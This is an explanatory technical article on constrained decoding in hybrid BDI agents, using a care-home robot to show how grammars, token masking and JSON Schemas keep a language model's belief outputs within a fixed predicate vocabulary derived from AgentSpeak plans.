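# Constrained decoding to a fixed predicate vocabulary in hybrid BDI agents

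## How a language model supplies beliefs to a BDI agent

A BDI agent is a program that decides what to do using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which are technical terms here. Its beliefs are database entries about its surroundings, its desires are the goals it is meant to reach, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to carrying out. The design comes from philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about action, and programmers have used it since the late 1980s in systems such as robots, spacecraft and unmanned aircraft. An agent's beliefs can be wrong, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, define them as its "probably incomplete, possibly incorrect" information.

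A hybrid BDI agent combines a BDI program with a language model. The language model turns free text, such as a carer's typed report, into beliefs, and the BDI program, which is the symbolic core of the hybrid, then makes the decisions. Engineers like this split because the core consists of explicit rules about which they can prove things, and nobody can yet prove comparable things about a large language model. However, the core accepts only a fixed list of terms, while a language model can write any string. Constrained decoding deals with this by blocking, during generation, any text that could not lead to an output in the core's terms.

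### Beliefs and plans

Most BDI languages descend from AgentSpeak. Rao (1996) designed it because theory and practice had diverged. The logics of belief and intention were too complex to compute with, so working systems kept beliefs, desires and intentions merely as data structures. AgentSpeak's usual interpreter is Jason, which is written in Java. According to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), the original language had no mechanism for updating beliefs from perception. Jason adds one. Gwendolen, a language built for verification, is based on Jason.

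The running example is a care home robot whose beliefs use five predicates. A predicate is a named property or relation that takes a fixed number of arguments, called its arity.

| Predicate | Arity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `fallen(P)` | 1 | person P has fallen |
| `asked_for_help(P)` | 1 | person P has asked for help |
| `refused_help(P)` | 1 | person P has refused help |
| `in_room(P,R)` | 2 | person P is in room R |
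| `smoke(R)` | 1 | there is smoke in room R |

Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. Lower-case names in the argument places are constants, each standing for a particular person or thing. The constants here are the persons `ahmed` and `brown` and the rooms `kitchen` and `bedroom`. A literal is a predicate with its arguments, or the negation of one, so `fallen(ahmed)` is a literal. Beliefs may not contain variables. The robot's vocabulary is the full list of predicates, argument types and constants that its core recognises. Filling in the constants in every possible way gives only twelve positive literals, two for each of the four one-place predicates and four for `in_room`. There are therefore 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of positive beliefs, including impossible ones that place Mrs Ahmed in two rooms at once.

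What the robot does about a fall depends on two plans:

```
+fallen(P) : not refused_help(P) <- call_nurse(P)
+fallen(P) : refused_help(P) <- stay_with(P)
```

Like any AgentSpeak plan, each has a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger, before the colon, names the event the plan responds to. The plus sign marks an addition, here of the belief that somebody has fallen. Slides from the Czech Technical University list six kinds of trigger, namely the addition or deletion of a belief, of a goal to achieve something, or of a goal to find something out. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition that the interpreter checks against the agent's current beliefs. The body, after the arrow, is a sequence of actions and further goals. Under these two plans, the robot calls the nurse for a fallen person who has not refused help, and stays with one who has. The other three predicates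 are used elsewhere in the program.

In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) specify how the interpreter chooses a plan. It first collects the relevant plans, those whose trigger unifies with the event. Two expressions unify if replacing variables can make them identical. For example, `fallen(P)` unifies with `fallen(ahmed)` when `ahmed` replaces `P`. The interpreter then keeps the applicable plans, those whose context follows from the agent's beliefs. If a context has several literals, the interpreter checks them one by one. A positive literal passes if it matches some belief, and a literal under `not` passes if it matches none. The interpreter picks one applicable plan, which becomes an intention, and starts executing its body.

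The agent interprets `not` as negation as failure, so it treats a statement as false if it does not believe it. The context `not refused_help(ahmed)` therefore holds if Mrs Ahmed accepted help, but also if nobody has told the robot whether she did. AgentSpeak programmers can instead use strong negation, written `~` in Jason, which requires the agent to believe that the statement is false, as lecture slides from the University of Liverpool explain. According to Jason's FAQ, an agent can also test for its own ignorance with `not p & not ~p`, though the programmer must prevent contradictory beliefs. Negation as failure is a reasonable default for a robot that has found somebody on the floor, since most people who have fallen and said nothing would want the nurse, but if a refusal is missing from the belief base, the robot will act as if the person had not refused.

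### Where the language model comes in

Jason accepts literals from any source. As Williams explains in *The Jason Interpreter*, anyone who connects Jason to a physical robot has to supply them, usually by translating sensor readings. In a hybrid agent, the language model translates text into literals.

A language model could also do other jobs in a BDI agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems that use machine learning for beliefs, desires, intentions or actions, and some use it for several of these. The hybrid considered here uses the language model only for beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) similarly recommends that robots in nuclear facilities use a BDI agent for executive decisions and neural networks only for narrow tasks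 such as classifying images.

ChatBDI (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025), whose motto is "think BDI, talk LLM", is a framework that lets people talk to Jason agents in ordinary language. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe more fully how it turns a sentence into a belief. An intermediary agent first asks the receiving agent which literals its program uses. A small model then converts the user's sentence and each literal into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and the intermediary picks the nearest literal. If none is near enough, the user sees a notice that the agent did not understand. Otherwise, the intermediary asks the language model to rewrite the nearest literal to fit the sentence. The result reaches the agent looking like a message from any other agent, and the language model plays no part in what the agent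 then decides.

Gatti and colleagues tested this translation on 229 sentences from ten domains, including a domestic robot. Finding the nearest literal succeeded in 82.9% of cases. Writing the complete literal exactly right succeeded in only 25.2%, and in 45% with the best model. The low scores partly reflect small models that could run on a laptop and strict scoring that counted a wrong capital letter or quotation mark as a failure. A current large model would very probably do much better. More importantly, some outputs had the wrong predicate name even though the researchers had given the model literals with the right one, because a prompt cannot prevent the model from using other names.

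One way to avoid the problem is to use no fixed names. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a design in which beliefs and plan contexts are natural-language sentences. A language inference model determines whether the beliefs entail the context. This removes the need for translation into literals, but which plan applies then depends on a neural network, not on explicit rules alone. Neither approach has been studied much so far, and *astra-langchain4j* (2026) reports little work to date on integrating language models into agent toolkits of this family.

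### Checking the core, generating the text

The reason for keeping the decisions in a symbolic core is model checking, which means exploring every possible run of a program to prove that a stated property always holds. Agent Java PathFinder does this for Gwendolen programs, and it works on the code that the agent will actually run, as Luckcuck and colleagues stress. Nobody can enumerate everything the world might do to a robot. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore work out from the program which perceptions can come in, and let the checker try all combinations of them. They state the properties in a temporal logic with added operators for what the agent believes, intends and does. Fisher and colleagues give this one for a robot that searches collapsed buildings:

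□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must also believe either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. If a run breaks this rule, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. A successful proof covers the agent's choices given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. The program can satisfy the rule even if the sensors missed a survivor under the rubble.

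A language model works quite differently. It generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. From the input and whatever output exists so far, the model computes a score for every token it has, typically tens of thousands of them or more. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software then picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ for an input x is the product of the steps:

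P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The model generates a predicate name token by token rather than choosing it from a list. When it starts to report a fall, a token that begins `fallen` and one that begins `has_fallen` may both have a fair probability, because both names are natural and the training text contains plenty of code in each style. If the vocabulary contains only `fallen`, token masking, the mechanism behind constrained decoding, sets the probability of the token that begins `has_fallen` to zero.

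### One report, start to finish

The robot receives this report: "Mrs Ahmed is on the kitchen floor. She told Mrs Brown not to call anyone." The correct translation is

```
fallen(ahmed)
in_room(ahmed,kitchen)
refused_help(ahmed)
```

The report doesn't contain the words "fallen" or "refused". The language model has to infer the fall from the mention of the floor, identify "she" as Mrs Ahmed, and interpret her instruction to Mrs Brown as a refusal of help.

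All three literals enter the belief base before any plan runs. That is a design decision, and the outcome depends on it. Williams describes two ways for information to get into a Jason agent. Perceptions arrive as a complete list, which updates the belief base in one go, and the interpreter then handles one event per cycle. Messages wait in a queue, and by default the interpreter takes only the first. If each literal came as a separate message with `fallen(ahmed)` at the head of the queue, the interpreter would look for a refusal, find none on record yet, and have the robot call the nurse whom Mrs Ahmed did not want. (Using the perception list as it stands has a catch of its own. The default update deletes whatever is missing from the latest list, so a later report that mentioned only smoke would wipe out the fall.)

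Once the agent has the three beliefs, the interpreter processes the event `+fallen(ahmed)`. Both plans are relevant, with P bound to `ahmed`. The first plan's context fails because `refused_help(ahmed)` is among the beliefs. The second plan's context holds for the same reason, so the robot carries out `stay_with(ahmed)`. Adding the other two beliefs also creates events, but these trigger neither plan.

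If the language model gets a predicate name slightly wrong and writes `refuses_help(ahmed)`, the belief base will not contain `refused_help(ahmed)`. Negation as failure then makes the first context true, and the robot calls the nurse against Mrs Ahmed's wishes.

If the language model writes `has_fallen(ahmed)` and gets the other two literals right, the care-home robot neither calls the nurse nor stays with Mrs Ahmed. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but unification compares predicate names symbol by symbol, and no plan mentions `has_fallen`, so the set of relevant plans is empty. Under the rule in Vieira and colleagues, the interpreter then discards the event and moves on to the next. They add that real interpreters normally start a failure procedure instead, but the procedure that the Jason FAQ describes deals with goals that an agent has failed to achieve, and a new belief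 from outside is not a goal. ChatBDI gives each agent an extra plan for messages it cannot process, which asks the sender to rephrase. The care-home robot has no such plan, so it just keeps `has_fallen(ahmed)` as a belief.

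## How constrained decoding works

A constrained decoder would have kept `has_fallen(ahmed)` out of the robot's belief base, because it rules out unsuitable tokens before the software picks one. To do that it needs a grammar, a finite set of rules that fixes exactly which strings count as allowed outputs. Five rules are enough for the care-home vocabulary:

```
report  ::= (literal "\n")*
literal ::= about "(" person ")"
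          | "in_room(" person "," room ")"
          | "smoke(" room ")"
about   ::= "fallen" | "asked_for_help" | "refused_help"
person  ::= "ahmed" | "brown"
room    ::= "kitchen" | "bedroom"
```

Each rule has a name on the left and its possible expansions on the right. Text in quotation marks stands for itself (`\n` is a line break), a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a star means zero or more repetitions. The model may therefore write nothing, which is the correct output for a report about the weather. The grammar allows only the twelve positive literals. An optional `"~"` before each literal would add strong negation.

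### The decoding loop

The software that applies the grammar is usually called a grammar engine. For every token of output, the engine and the model go through the same steps:

1. The engine works out where the text so far stands in the grammar. After `fallen(`, for example, a person must come next.
2. It finds every token that would leave a text which can still grow into a complete allowed output. This gives the mask, a yes or no for each token.
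3. The language model computes its scores for all tokens as usual.
4. The software replaces the score of every forbidden token with minus infinity. Softmax turns that into a probability of zero and makes the rest sum to one.
5. The software draws a token from the new probabilities, or takes the likeliest.
6. It appends the token to the text and starts again.

The loop stops at the end marker, which is a token like any other. The mask permits it only when the text is already a complete report. If A is the set of permitted tokens at some step and p(v) the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

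q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u ∈ A} p(u) if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot's model has processed the report about Mrs Ahmed and is about to generate its first predicate name. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each name is a single token and that `smoke` and `asked_for_help` have negligible probability.

| Token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `collapsed` | 0.45 | 0 |
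| `fallen` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `in_room` | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| `refused_help` | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 |

The permitted tokens' probabilities sum to 0.50, so renormalizing doubles each one. `fallen` remains twice as likely as `in_room`. The 0.45 from `collapsed` goes to the permitted tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, whether or not they are similar to it in meaning.

After `fallen`, the grammar allows only an opening bracket, and then only `ahmed` or `brown`. When only one token is valid, the engine can append it without running the model, as *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, notes. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested the Guidance engine, which uses this shortcut, on a set of function calls. It took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

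The documentation of LLGuidance, an engine from Microsoft Research, describes an alternative to masking in which the engine draws a token, tests it, and, if it fails, excludes it and draws again. The resulting probabilities are the same as with a mask, but an unlucky step could go through almost the whole token list while the GPU sits idle. An engine that prepares a full mask can do so on the CPU while the GPU computes the scores, so the constraint adds almost no time if the mask is ready before the scores. According to the documentation, that leaves between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds per mask.

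### From patterns to automata

The simplest way to build a mask is to test every token at every step, which means about 128,000 tests per step for Meta's Llama 3.1. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes a method that does this work before generation starts. The method, available in the open-source library Outlines, takes a regular expression, a compact pattern for a set of strings. The care-home grammar can be rewritten as a regular expression because nothing in it nests to unlimited depth.

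A compiler turns the regular expression into a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character. The current state holds everything about the text so far that affects what may follow. `fallen(` and `refused_help(` lead to the same state because both must be followed by a person and a closing bracket. `in_room(` leads to a different state because a comma must follow the person.

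Outlines then runs every token through the automaton from every state, character by character. If the automaton can process the whole token from a state, the token goes on that state's list of allowed tokens. During generation the engine only looks up the list for the current state, and the average lookup time does not grow with the number of tokens. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy model whose only tokens are `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, every token except `A` is allowed. After the model has written `.2`, only `42` and `1` are allowed, because a number can't have a second decimal point.

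The drawback is the time it takes to prepare the grammar before decoding starts. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Outlines typically took 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, while Guidance took about a hundredth of a second or less. This delay hardly matters for a robot whose vocabulary stays the same for months, because the engine can compile the grammar once and reuse it.

### Tokens that straddle symbols

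In the decimal example, the token `.2` covers a decimal point and a digit, which are separate symbols in the grammar. Such mismatches are common because a model's tokens are derived from the statistics of its training text, not from the grammar. For example, `fallen(ahmed)` might be split into `fall`, `en(`, `ah`, `med` and `)`, where `en(` finishes the predicate name and opens the argument list.

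Conventional parsers, such as those in compilers, are designed to process the whole text, cutting it into symbols and then checking their order. Willard and Louf give the example of the Python line `def foo(): pass`, where one token ends after the `f` of `foo` and the next is `oo(`. At `def f`, a conventional parser would report a function named `f`, but a constrained decoding engine has to allow the name either to continue or to end there and be followed by a bracket. The engine could avoid this by permitting only tokens that fit inside one symbol, but then it would forbid tokens such as `en(` and push the model towards token sequences it seldom produces. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* calls a method "minimally invasive" if every valid output the model can generate remains possible.

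A finite automaton handles straddling tokens fairly easily because it reads characters directly, without grouping them into symbols. Nested outputs are harder to handle. If the robot's core accepted beliefs about who said what, such as `said(brown,said(ahmed,fallen(ahmed)))`, nested to any depth, no finite automaton could check that the brackets balance, because it would have to count without limit. That requires a context-free grammar, in which a rule can refer to itself. The matching machine is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack on which it records the rules it is currently inside. Because the stack can grow without limit, a list of allowed tokens can't be prepared in advance for every situation.

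Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that most tokens can be checked without the whole stack. If a token stays inside the current rule or opens a new rule within it, the top of the stack determines whether it is valid, so the engine can check it beforehand. Only tokens that finish the current rule and continue beyond it require the rest of the stack. In the care-home grammar, for example, the token `med)` is valid after `fallen(ah` but not after `in_room(ah`, where a comma and a room must follow the name. The rule for persons is the same in both places, and only the rest of the stack shows which rule referred to it. With Llama 3.1 and a grammar for JSON, a standard text format for structured data, 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens needed a check during generation. XGrammar reduced this to 120 by working out in advance what could follow each rule.

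LLGuidance computes each mask only when it is needed. It stores the tokens in a tree where tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. After `smoke(` the next character must be `k` or `b`, so the engine drops every other branch without checking the tokens on it. A fast regular-expression component handles most of the remaining checks, and only 0.1% to 1% of tokens involve the slower full parser. A mask takes about 50 microseconds on average. LLGuidance's developers report that XGrammar is faster when its preparation suits the grammar, but that this preparation can take seconds and occasionally minutes.

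The two designs have since become more similar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also builds masks on demand, and it reuses pieces that several grammars share. It reports almost no overhead. *STAGE* (2026), which is mainly about training models to write JSON, reports more overhead from constrained decoding, with 9% higher median latency, 15% lower throughput and 19 milliseconds to compile each schema. The lower throughput would matter to a provider with millions of users, but not to a robot that reads a few dozen short reports a day.

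### The vocabulary as a JSON Schema

Commercial providers mostly take constraints as a JSON Schema, written in a standard language for describing the fields, types and values that a JSON object may have. The engine translates the schema into a grammar. A constraint that only requires valid JSON is much weaker. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on about 100 requests, each with a schema. Every model did better with a general JSON grammar than with no constraint, and better still with a grammar made from the schema.

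The simplest schema for the robot would have one field for the predicate, one for the first argument and one for an optional second argument, each with an enumerated list of values. That is a poor schema. It allows five predicates, four constants in the first place, and four constants or nothing in the second, which makes 100 combinations, and only twelve of them are literals in the vocabulary. The other 88 include smoke in Mrs Ahmed and a kitchen that has refused help. To tie the type of an argument to the predicate, the schema needs a separate branch for each pattern of arguments:

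```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"beliefs": {"type": "array", "items": {"anyOf": [
   {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "predicate": {"type": "string",
                    "enum": ["fallen", "asked_for_help", "refused_help"]},
      "person": {"type": "string", "enum": ["ahmed", "brown"]}},
    "required": ["predicate", "person"],
    "additionalProperties": false},
   {"type": "object",
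    "properties": {
      "predicate": {"type": "string", "enum": ["in_room"]},
      "person": {"type": "string", "enum": ["ahmed", "brown"]},
      "room": {"type": "string", "enum": ["kitchen", "bedroom"]}},
    "required": ["predicate", "person", "room"],
    "additionalProperties": false},
   {"type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "predicate": {"type": "string", "enum": ["smoke"]},
      "room": {"type": "string", "enum": ["kitchen", "bedroom"]}},
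    "required": ["predicate", "room"],
    "additionalProperties": false}]}}},
 "required": ["beliefs"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

`enum` lists the permitted values and `anyOf` offers alternatives. Once the model has written `"predicate": "smoke"`, only the last branch is still possible, so the next field must be a room. A few lines of ordinary code then turn each object into a literal. The schema is longer than the grammar but allows the same twelve literals. (Tool calls work in much the same way. As Li and colleagues note, the name of the tool determines the schema for its arguments, so an engineer could also declare `in_room` as a tool with a person and a room as its parameters.)

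Some details of the schema are there to meet providers' requirements. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, requires the outermost level to be an object and does not allow `anyOf` there, so the list of beliefs is inside a field. It also limits a schema to 1,000 enumerated values. The schema above lists every person twice and every room twice, so a home with 300 residents and 200 rooms would need 1,005 values, just over the limit.

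Neither version prevents the model from placing Mrs Ahmed in the kitchen and the bedroom in the same report, because the grammar treats each literal separately. The grammar could track which residents already have a room, but if the literals can come in any order, the number of states doubles with each resident. An engineer can avoid this by changing the output format so that each resident has one field, which takes either a room or null. No change of format can make a fixed grammar depend on something outside the output, such as the robot's existing beliefs or what actually happened in the kitchen.

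The full JSON Schema language can express constraints that no context-free grammar can. Its if-then-else construct could tie arguments to predicates, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists it as a supported feature, so `anyOf` is safer.

### The guarantee and its limits

If the engine computes every mask exactly and the grammar allows at least one output, any generation that stops at the end marker is well-formed, because the mask permits the end marker only when the text is complete. Generation also never gets stuck if the token list includes every single byte, as it normally does. The empty text can grow into an allowed output, and the mask permits only tokens that leave the text completable. At each step, then, either the text is complete and the end marker is permitted, or at least one single-byte token can extend it.

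Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, call a constraint reliable if the text can be completed at every step. They note in a footnote that this definition leaves out the maximum length, as most earlier work does. The omission matters in practice because the care-home grammar never forces the model to stop, and every real system cuts the output off after a set number of tokens. A cut in the middle of `in_room(ahmed,kit` is easy to notice, but a cut at the end of a line is much worse because every line that remains is a valid literal. If the output stops after `fallen(ahmed)` and `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)`, the refusal is missing and the robot calls the nurse. JSON is safer because an output that breaks off lacks its closing brackets and will not parse. With the line-based grammar, an engineer should require a closing line such as `end`, or have the program check why the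 generation stopped.

The proof also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in tokens in any order, so checking the beginning of the text isn't enough. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests whether the gaps can be filled so that the whole text becomes valid, but the test allows a gap to hold any number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues show that it can therefore accept a token that leaves too little room for valid text. In C, for example, the brackets after `for` must contain two semicolons, which usually take two tokens, and the test may accept a closing bracket that leaves room for only one. Their method fills the gaps with the model's likely tokens and accepts a new token only if one of the resulting texts can be completed.

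The other assumption, that the engine computes every mask exactly, is the one that fails most often. An engine may reject a schema that uses an unsupported feature, accept the schema but ignore that feature, or have a bug.

### How much of JSON Schema the engines cover

Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench to find out how common this is. It contains 9,558 schemas in ten collections, taken from public code on GitHub, function calls, Kubernetes configuration files and other real uses. They tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google. For each schema they recorded whether the engine accepted it and whether the output then satisfied it according to a standard validator. The open-source engines all ran with the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and had 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 more to generate. The easiest and the hardest collection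 were left out of the experiments. These are the results for the simplest of the remaining collections and for a hard one:

| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: satisfied | GitHub, hard: accepted | GitHub, hard: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
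| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

OpenAI and Google used their own, stronger models, so their figures for satisfied schemas aren't directly comparable with the rest. Both accepted few schemas and nearly always satisfied the ones they accepted. Outlines did badly on the hard collection largely because it ran out of time.

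A model may produce a valid output even if the constraint doesn't work, so Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which has valid and invalid examples for 45 groups of features. XGrammar had compilation failures in only 3 groups but allowed at least one invalid output in 38. Guidance had compilation failures in 25 groups but allowed an invalid output in only 1. Guidance's behaviour is clearly preferable for an agent with a verified core, because an engineer finds out about a rejected schema when it fails to compile, while a constraint that the engine silently drops may go unnoticed until the core receives a predicate outside its vocabulary.

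These results are from early 2025, and some are outdated. According to the LLGuidance documentation, OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance by May 2025 and supports more of JSON Schema as a result.

Later in 2025, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick questioned whether masking was worth the trouble in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. They used the same 9,558 schemas to compare the providers' constrained modes with a simple loop in which the model writes freely and a validator checks the result. If there are errors, the model sees them and tries again, up to five times.

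| Model | Constrained mode | Loop, first attempt | Loop, final | Time, constrained | Time, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 86% | 94% | 1.7 s | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 91% | 98% | 1.9 s | 3.1 s |

The percentages are the share of schemas for which the system produced valid output. Even the first free attempt did better than the constrained mode. A service that rejects a schema scores zero on it, and these rejections probably account for most of the gap. On the function calls, which resemble the robot's schema far more than a giant configuration file does, GPT-5 nano got 97.0% in constrained mode and 98.8% with the loop. On the largest GitHub schemas, it got 9.5% and 92.1%.

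Lee and colleagues attribute part of the problem to theory, since context-free grammars cannot express some of JSON Schema. They include minimum and maximum values among these features, which seems too pessimistic. Even a regular expression can describe a range of whole numbers, and OpenAI's guide now lists both keywords as supported. Their other explanations are more convincing, such as misaligned tokens, automata that grow too large and features that nobody has implemented yet.

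The study is a weaker objection for the care-home robot than it seems, because the robot's schema needs only basic features. Lee and colleagues also say that masking may remain useful for unfamiliar languages, for systems that need a fast answer and for those that get only one attempt. The loop's advantage is that a validator can check the full schema language. Like masking, the loop keeps unknown predicates out of the belief base if it discards every invalid output. But it can run out of attempts and return nothing, leaving the robot with no new belief about, for example, a person on the kitchen floor.

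### What providers promise in late 2026

OpenAI promises in its guide that the model will always follow the supplied schema, so developers need not worry about invalid enumerated values. The exceptions are safety refusals, which arrive in a separate field, and outputs cut off by the token limit or a content filter. If a schema uses an unsupported feature, the developer gets an error. OpenAI also warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes", meaning wrong values in the right format.

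Anthropic launched its version of structured outputs as a test in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The current documentation, *Structured outputs*, states that the feature uses constrained decoding. Its guarantee also excludes refusals and responses that reach the token limit, and unsupported features produce an error. *Strict tool use* extends the guarantee to the arguments of tool calls.

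Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values. The model may return a value that differs from the schema in a capital letter, typically at the start of a word after a space, and no error appears. This is a problem for a BDI agent because AgentSpeak treats capitalised names as variables, so the `Ahmed` in `fallen(Ahmed)` would no longer refer to a particular person. The robot's constants contain no spaces, so the problem is unlikely but still possible. Converting the values to lower case before they reach the core prevents it.

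According to the same page, Anthropic stores schemas separately for up to 24 hours, without the protections that apply to prompts and answers, and tells customers not to put protected health information in them, including in enumerated values. A list of care-home residents could well count as protected health information, so a cautious engineer would use codes like `p17` in the schema and explain in the prompt who they stand for.

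Google also says in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) that its structured outputs guarantee adherence to a schema. It warns in its documentation that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and a developer complains in the forum post *Please document allowed schema complexity* that the limit has to be found by trial and error. Another post, *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, describes a more serious fault, in which Gemini ignored a schema sent through an OpenAI-compatible interface, although the same schema worked through Google's own interface.

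That is one user's report, and Google may have fixed the fault since. But a similar mistake can happen with any provider, and the robot's program can guard against it with little computation by checking that each incoming literal is in the list of twelve and that the generation ended normally.

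## Deriving the allowed vocabulary from the agent's program

An engineer can write the grammar for the care-home robot's twelve literals by hand. A larger agent may have hundreds of plans, and a hand-maintained list will eventually differ from the program. If the grammar lacks a plan's triggering predicate, no report can trigger that plan. If it contains a predicate that no plan mentions, the language model can produce beliefs that have no effect, as happened with `has_fallen(ahmed)`. Deriving the list from the source code avoids both problems, but the source code doesn't contain everything the grammar needs.

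### What the list has to fix

Predicate names and arities are the easiest part of the vocabulary to derive because they appear in the plans. The arity matters as much as the name, since `in_room(ahmed)` does not unify with `in_room(P,R)`.

Argument types take more work. AgentSpeak has no type declarations, so nothing in the language rules out `smoke(ahmed)`. The variables in the plans do give some clues. Suppose the robot's other three predicates appear in these plans:

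```
+asked_for_help(P) : in_room(P,R) <- go_to(R)
+smoke(R) : in_room(P,R) <- lead_out(P,R)
```

In the upper plan, `P` is the argument of `asked_for_help` and the first argument of `in_room`, so the same constants should fit both places. In the lower plan, `R` links `smoke` to the second argument of `in_room`. The two plans for a fall link `fallen` to `refused_help` in the same way. That gives three groups of argument places where the grammar has only two types, because no plan links `fallen` to `in_room`. An engineer knows that the people who fall are the same people who are in rooms, but a tool can't infer this from the source code. A shared variable also shows only that two types overlap. If the program tracked wheelchairs with `in_room` as well, the tool might accept a wheelchair as the argument of `asked_for_help`.

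The constants may come from the agent's initial beliefs, but more often they come from outside the program. Here they come from the home's register of residents and its floor plan. With p persons and r rooms, the robot has 3p + r + pr positive literals, which is 12 for two persons and two rooms, and 61,100 for 300 persons and 200 rooms. The grammar stays short even then, because it lists each person and room only once. A new resident has no constant until somebody adds one.

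Some arguments have no finite list of possible values. In an auction example from Gatti and colleagues, a user offers 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on December 15th, which should become `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`. A grammar can list the months and allow any whole number as the price. For the cities, the engineer has to choose between a list, which will be incomplete, and free text, which lets the model write the same city in several ways. Free text keeps the predicate and its arity fixed, but a plan written for `athens` still won't match `athens_greece`.

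Whether the list needs negative literals depends on how the plans test for them. The context `not refused_help(P)` only requires that the belief be absent, so the robot's grammar can omit negative literals, but a plan that tested `~refused_help(P)` would need them. Without negative literals, if Mrs Ahmed changes her mind and wants the nurse after all, no positive literal cancels her refusal. Jason's `untell` message type removes a belief, and an engineer could allow it for this predicate alone.

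`untell` is one of Jason's speech acts. A speech act is what somebody does by saying something, such as informing, asking or requesting, and every Jason message states its speech act separately from its content. The same few words about a kitchen can therefore have quite different effects:

| Typed text | Speech act | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Mrs Ahmed is in the kitchen." | `tell` | adds a belief |
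| "Is Mrs Ahmed in the kitchen?" | `askOne` | replies with a matching belief, if it has one |
| "Go to the kitchen." | `achieve` | adopts a goal |

The care-home robot only reads reports, so its program can treat every output as a `tell`. A visitor who types "unlock the front door" then cannot give the robot a goal, because the grammar has no output that expresses one. The visitor could still falsely report a fall. If the robot also took requests, the grammar should make the permitted content depend on the speech act, since goals and beliefs come from different lists.

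### Collecting the list

ChatBDI automatically collects an agent's vocabulary in a list. It starts with the agent's current beliefs, then goes through its plans and adds every belief that appears as a trigger or in a context. For the care-home robot, assuming it starts without beliefs, the first plan for a fall yields `fallen(P)` and `refused_help(P)`, and the second adds nothing new. The plan for requests yields `asked_for_help(P)` and `in_room(P,R)`, and the plan for smoke yields `smoke(R)`, which gives exactly the five predicates. A separate list holds the triggers of all plans, including those that respond to goals.

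The procedure does not look at plan bodies, and a body can also consult beliefs. An engineer might have written the plan for requests like this:

```
+asked_for_help(P) <- ?in_room(P,R); go_to(R)
```

The question mark makes the robot look up the room while the plan is running. If no other plan had `in_room` in its trigger or context, the procedure would miss it, so the grammar would block it and the robot would never find anybody who asked for help. The procedure is easy to extend to plan bodies.

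A vocabulary derived from the program can also include too much. Programs often contain beliefs that the agent records for itself, such as `nurse_called(P)`, or that only a sensor should supply, such as a low battery, and these appear in contexts like any others. If a typed report could produce `nurse_called(ahmed)`, a mistranslation might stop the robot from calling the nurse. An engineer therefore has to go through the list and remove any predicate that text should not be able to change. Jason also labels each belief with its source, as in `alliance[source(ag3)]`, so a plan can require a belief to come from a particular source.

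ChatBDI does all this while the agent is running. It sends the agent new plans that make it report its vocabulary, and it asks again for every user message. It therefore works with existing agents without changes to their source code, and the list always includes the latest beliefs. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that adding plans to a running agent may raise security concerns. If the agent has a verified core, another objection is that the model checker never saw the added plans. It is better to run the same procedure over the source code before deployment and build the grammar from the result.

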